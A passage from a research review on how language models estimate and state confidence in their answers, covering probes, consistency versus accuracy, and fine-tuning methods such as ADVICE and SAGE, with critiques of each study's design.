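Lin and colleagues had ruled out only three crude signs of difficulty as the source of GPT-3's confidence. Kapoor and colleagues ran a broader test. They took the training data for their best design and replaced each of the model's answers with an incorrect option, but kept the mark showing whether the original answer was right. Because the marks did not describe the new answers, a model trained on this data could learn only which questions tend to get wrong answers.

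The models trained on swapped answers did about as well as a frozen probe trained on the real ones, but clearly worse than models of the same design trained on the real answers. So much of the signal came from the question alone, and the rest came from the answer. Kapoor and colleagues compare judging from the question alone to guessing how often a friend makes mistakes in a foreign language you don't understand, by recognizing the language and recalling the friend's past record in it.

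The experiment may overstate how much the answer contributes. A model that saw only wrong answers in training must also judge right ones in testing, and this mismatch could lower its score. Leaving out the answer in both training and testing would avoid the problem. The experiment also can't separate difficulty from consistency, because a model could estimate either from the question.

Kapoor and colleagues then trained models to judge each other's answers. Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC when judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B had when judging its own answers. They also trained classifiers on embeddings from sBERT and OpenAI, which contain no information from inside either model. On open-ended questions, these classifiers did about as well as probes on the models' frozen activations, although fine-tuning the models worked much better than either.

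They present this as evidence against Kadavath and colleagues, who they say suggested that models are best at evaluating their own answers and that confidence is linked to self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) experiments had found only slight evidence of self-knowledge, and the Mistral result shows that a good judge doesn't need access to the answering model's internals.

But Mistral 7B was also the stronger model, at least on the paper's programming problems. A stronger model can often spot a wrong answer because it can produce the right one, and this advantage could hide a smaller benefit that models get from judging their own answers. A fairer comparison would use two models of equal ability, each judging its own answers and the other's.

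More recent work shows that models state higher confidence in answers that appear to be their own, but this does not suggest self-knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six chat models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its options given as the answer. They placed the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. For phrases such as "very high", converted to numbers, the gap was 27 points.

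The researchers tried every option, including ones the model would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from where the answer appeared, not from any record of how the model had produced it. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the ECE of the percentages by 0.18 on average. But only a quarter of the options were right, so almost any general drop in confidence would have improved calibration. The lower ECE therefore doesn't show that the models became better at recognizing right answers.

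### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

In September 2026, Yax and colleagues directly compared consistency and accuracy in ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and the medical dataset MedMCQA, along with their own arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each came in versions with four and ten options, making five datasets in total. The test questions covered whole categories absent from training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

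With multiple choice, both quantities follow from the probabilities that the model gives to the options. *Accuracy* on a question is the probability of the correct option. *Consistency* depends on how concentrated the probabilities are:

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here M is the number of options and p_j is the probability of option j. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

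The training was similar to that for P(IK). The researchers added LoRA matrices and a linear probe that read the model's final activations after the question but before any answer. They trained both to predict accuracy using a squared-error loss, with five runs per model and dataset. On the test topics, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 for the models' written estimates before training to 0.73 for the probe's estimates after training. Some of the increase may come from using a probe instead of written numbers.

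Whether the probe tracked consistency or accuracy more closely depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence matched accuracy well on questions the model reliably got right, but was far too high on many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although accuracy did on many questions. On held-out arithmetic, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

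The other models showed a similar pattern. On the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder kinds of problem in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a separate topic.

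Further tests supported this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic answered medical or MMLU-Pro questions, their confidence again followed consistency. The researchers also used embeddings to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to consistency and further from accuracy on more distant questions. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explained about a quarter of the variation.

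Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer knows after seeing how the model performs on certain topics, which resembles Kapoor and colleagues' example of the friend's language record. On this view, the near-perfect result on arithmetic involves less self-examination than the weaker result on medicine.

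Two details support the distinction. Consistency tracking appeared early in training, before accuracy tracking. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared, so the consistency signal is not just a copy of the model's output probabilities.

### When a model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Using natural logarithms, its consistency is

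$$1 - \frac{-0.97\log 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01\log 0.01}{\log 4} = 1 - \frac{0.168}{1.386} \approx 0.88$$

Consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but accuracy is 0.97 if the model favors the right option and 0.01 if it favors a wrong one:

| Probabilities of the four options | Consistency | Accuracy if the favored option is right | Accuracy if another option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
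| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 25% each | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a model's confidence depends only on how consistently it gives an answer, it will be as confident in a consistent mistake as in a consistent correct answer. Training on labels based on agreement rates teaches the model this weakness. Yax and colleagues trained on true accuracy, so consistent mistakes got low labels, but the models were still too confident in such mistakes on unfamiliar topics. Accuracy labels seem to reduce this overconfidence mainly on questions similar to the training questions. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones, in which case nothing inside the model would distinguish the two.

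Their results show less clearly whether a model's confidence tracks its own consistency or the general difficulty of the question, because different models often answer the same questions consistently. In the analysis of distance from the training data, the researchers averaged accuracy, consistency and confidence over all ten models, which removes the differences between models. Comparing each model's confidence with the consistency of the other nine would help tell the two explanations apart.

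Their results also have limited bearing on verbalized confidence. They read the trained confidence from a probe, not from text, and did so before the model answered, so it had no answer to check. The fine-tuned versions could no longer answer questions. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, and the model did not write out its reasoning, a step that can expose mistakes. The experiment shows what a model can learn to predict from a question, but a confidence stated after the answer could reflect more information.

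In untrained models, stated confidence also seems to reflect how firmly the model holds its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found this even though its prompt explicitly asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four large models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. Stated confidence in the first round helped predict which questions each model would decline in the second, even when token probabilities were also used as a predictor. But it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

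### Confidence before and after the answer

If confidence depends on the particular answer, it should improve once the model has written one. Kale tested this in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026) with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models, without fine-tuning them. The questions came from nine datasets covering facts, logic and mathematics. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated and better at ranking after they had answered, but most of the gains were modest.

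For the open-weight models, Kale also trained linear probes on activations from before and after the answer. These are the average AUROCs:

| Questions | Before the answer | Before the answer, trained to match the later probe | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The probe used after the answer had a higher AUROC in all three areas than the probe used before it. But the earlier probe already had 58% to 80% of the later probe's advantage over guessing, measured as AUROC minus 0.5.

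The predictor in the middle column used only activations from before the answer, but Kale trained it on the later probe's outputs instead of right-or-wrong marks. It closed more than half of the gap in each area, so much of the later probe's advantage came from information that was available before the answer but hard to learn from the marks alone. The rest could come from judging the answer, or from noticing that the model would rarely give that answer.

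*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 20% just before it. Intervening at the earlier position did not change the stated confidence. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a step separate from producing the answer.

An evaluation made after the answer may not measure whether the answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of model components that raise stated confidence, then substituted other answers. The components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

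### Training confidence to depend on the answer

In *ADVICE* (ACL 2026), Seo, Lim and Kim argue that chat models are overconfident mainly because they ignore their own answers. They gave Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each confidence level. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions was close to zero in most cases, meaning that changing the answer barely changed the probabilities.

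This finding doesn't establish what causes overconfidence. A model that states 95% on everything will also state 95% whatever answer it sees, so ignoring the answer could result from stated confidences clustering near the top of the scale. Showing that the model ignores the answer in particular would require evidence that its confidence varies more between questions than between answers to the same question.

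Their training method offers a way to reduce the influence of difficulty. From 4,000 TriviaQA questions, they kept those the model got right under greedy decoding and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model's samples. This produced about 1,000 training examples for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral. Because each question appears with one right and one wrong answer, the model can't use the question's difficulty to tell which answer should get the higher confidence.

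Let μ_r and μ_w be the model's average confidence for the right and wrong answers, and D the divergence between the two sets of confidence probabilities. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \max(0,\,0.6 - D) + \max\bigl(0,\,1-(\mu_r-\mu_w)\bigr) + \bigl|1-(\mu_r+\mu_w)\bigr|$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the right answer, which helps preserve the model's ability to answer. The second rewards different confidence distributions for the two answers, and the third puts the right answer's confidence above the wrong one's. The last makes the two confidences add up to 100%, which keeps the model from raising or lowering both.

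The last term also discards useful information. It keeps the model from using a question's difficulty as a shortcut, but a calibrated model should take difficulty into account. If the model can't tell the two answers apart, it minimizes the loss by stating 50% for both. But on an easy type of question, where 90% of its answers are right, the calibrated confidence for an answer it can't assess is 90%.

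The choice of questions allows another shortcut. In every training pair, the right answer is the model's greedy answer, and the wrong one comes from its samples. The model could therefore learn to state high confidence whenever it sees the answer it would normally give. No training example penalizes high confidence in a wrong greedy answer, so the method could strengthen consistency tracking instead of correctness tracking.

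Seo and colleagues compared ADVICE with ConfTuner. The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA and averages for MMLU and LogiQA, a logic test, neither of which they used for training:

| Model | TriviaQA: untrained | TriviaQA: ADVICE | TriviaQA: ConfTuner | New sets: untrained | New sets: ADVICE | New sets: ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
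| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

ADVICE greatly improved on the untrained models, with little change in the accuracy of their answers. But when Seo and colleagues trained Mistral and Gemma with each method on the same data, ConfTuner ranked answers better for both. For Llama they used the published ConfTuner model, which had been trained on different questions, so its lower score is weaker evidence of how the methods compare. The paper reports that ADVICE won 19 of 24 comparisons on the new sets, but its published scores show 16 wins, half of them for Llama.

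Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with blank padding tokens to check whether ADVICE had made confidence depend on the answer. The untrained models still stated high confidence, while the trained ones shifted sharply toward the lowest levels. The trained models evidently use the answer, but this is an easy test because a model can recognize that a blank isn't a good answer without knowing the subject. The AUROCs on new questions are better evidence, and they don't show that ADVICE's loss works better than training on right-or-wrong labels with a proper scoring rule.

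### Training for consistency on purpose

*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains stated uncertainty to match how much a model's sampled responses differ. The paper's full title describes this target as "answer-conditioned", meaning that the measure treats responses with different final answers as different, even if their wording is similar. A general measure of similarity in meaning might treat 52 and 53 as almost the same answer. The target doesn't depend on whether a particular answer is right.

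The method samples K responses and builds a table of the similarities between every pair, with lower values where the final answers disagree. Dividing the table by the sum of its diagonal gives a matrix P. The target uncertainty is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\log K}\,\text{tr}(P \log P)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. U is 0 if all the responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. After a supervised stage that teaches the output format, further training favors uncertainty statements close to U. The loss applies only to those statements, not to the answers.

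Shi and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.020 on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. This can't be a score against right and wrong answers. In the half of the test on which the model was most confident, 26% of the answers were wrong, which is 13% of the whole test. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that right answers with lower confidence made up at least another 12%. If t is the confidence at the boundary between the two groups, the Brier score is at least

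$$0.13\,t^2 + 0.12\,(1-t)^2 \ge 0.06$$

So the reported score presumably measures the distance from U. It shows that the model learned to describe its own consistency, and it can't be compared with the Brier scores from other experiments.

Judging by the accuracy figures, this consistency was useful. On TriviaQA, 44% of the answers in the model's more confident half were right when the researchers prompted it without training, compared with 65% after training. On MMLU-Pro, the figure rose from 32.5% to 57%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "stable but wrong" and recommend using their method alongside checks on correctness. For questions without an answer key, consistency may be the best available target, as long as nobody presents it to users as the chance of being right.

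### Labels from inside the model

The experiments so far don't establish why stated confidence is often worse than a probe. In Kale's tests, run after the model had answered, the best probe's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.15 higher than that of the open-weight models' stated confidence. *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 preprint on the research repository Zenodo, argues that the information is present inside the model but isn't expressed in the text it writes.

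The preprint covers eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In seven of them, linear probes separated right from wrong responses with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. The preprint proposes supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, using each probe's output as the confidence label. After this training, stated confidence in models of up to 32 billion parameters had 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to rank answers. Repeating the training with six random seeds gave similar results in each of three smaller models.

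The method worked less well on a larger model. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.797, but only when software read the probabilities of the possible confidence values instead of the printed number. The best result on school mathematics, an AUROC of 0.862, also came from those probabilities. A developer with access to the probabilities could obtain these scores, but the printed numbers that users see might score lower.

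To test whether the information fails to reach the output, the preprint copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying them at the position where the model writes its confidence moved the confidence in the expected direction, but copying them in the middle of the question did not. This is reasonable evidence that the position matters, but the preprint doesn't trace the effect to particular components. The intervention also changed 17% of the answers, so it affected more than confidence.

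Other work supports the view that internal and stated confidence can differ. Cacioli describes a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions in their activations. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested models in short dialogues and found that the probability they assigned to "True" was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and that it changed mainly when someone contradicted the model with a wrong alternative. Changes in stated confidence came mostly from one model and depended on how far the conversation had gone rather than on the evidence.

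The preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its strongest claim goes further than its results. A recovery above 100% means the fine-tuned model ranked answers better than the probe that supplied its labels, so training must have done more than pass on the probe's signal. It may have averaged out the probe's errors or used information that a linear probe can't detect. The preprint reports good transfer to two other factual datasets, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834, but a signal based on consistency should also transfer.

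The probe's AUROC also doesn't show whether the probe detects correctness, difficulty or consistency. Like the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, it may help little in choosing between two answers to the same question. A model fine-tuned on labels from such a probe could learn to report its internal state and still fail to recognize a confident mistake. Training the probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions, including questions where the model's favored answer is wrong, would show whether the model's internal state contains any information about correctness that fine-tuning could teach it to report.
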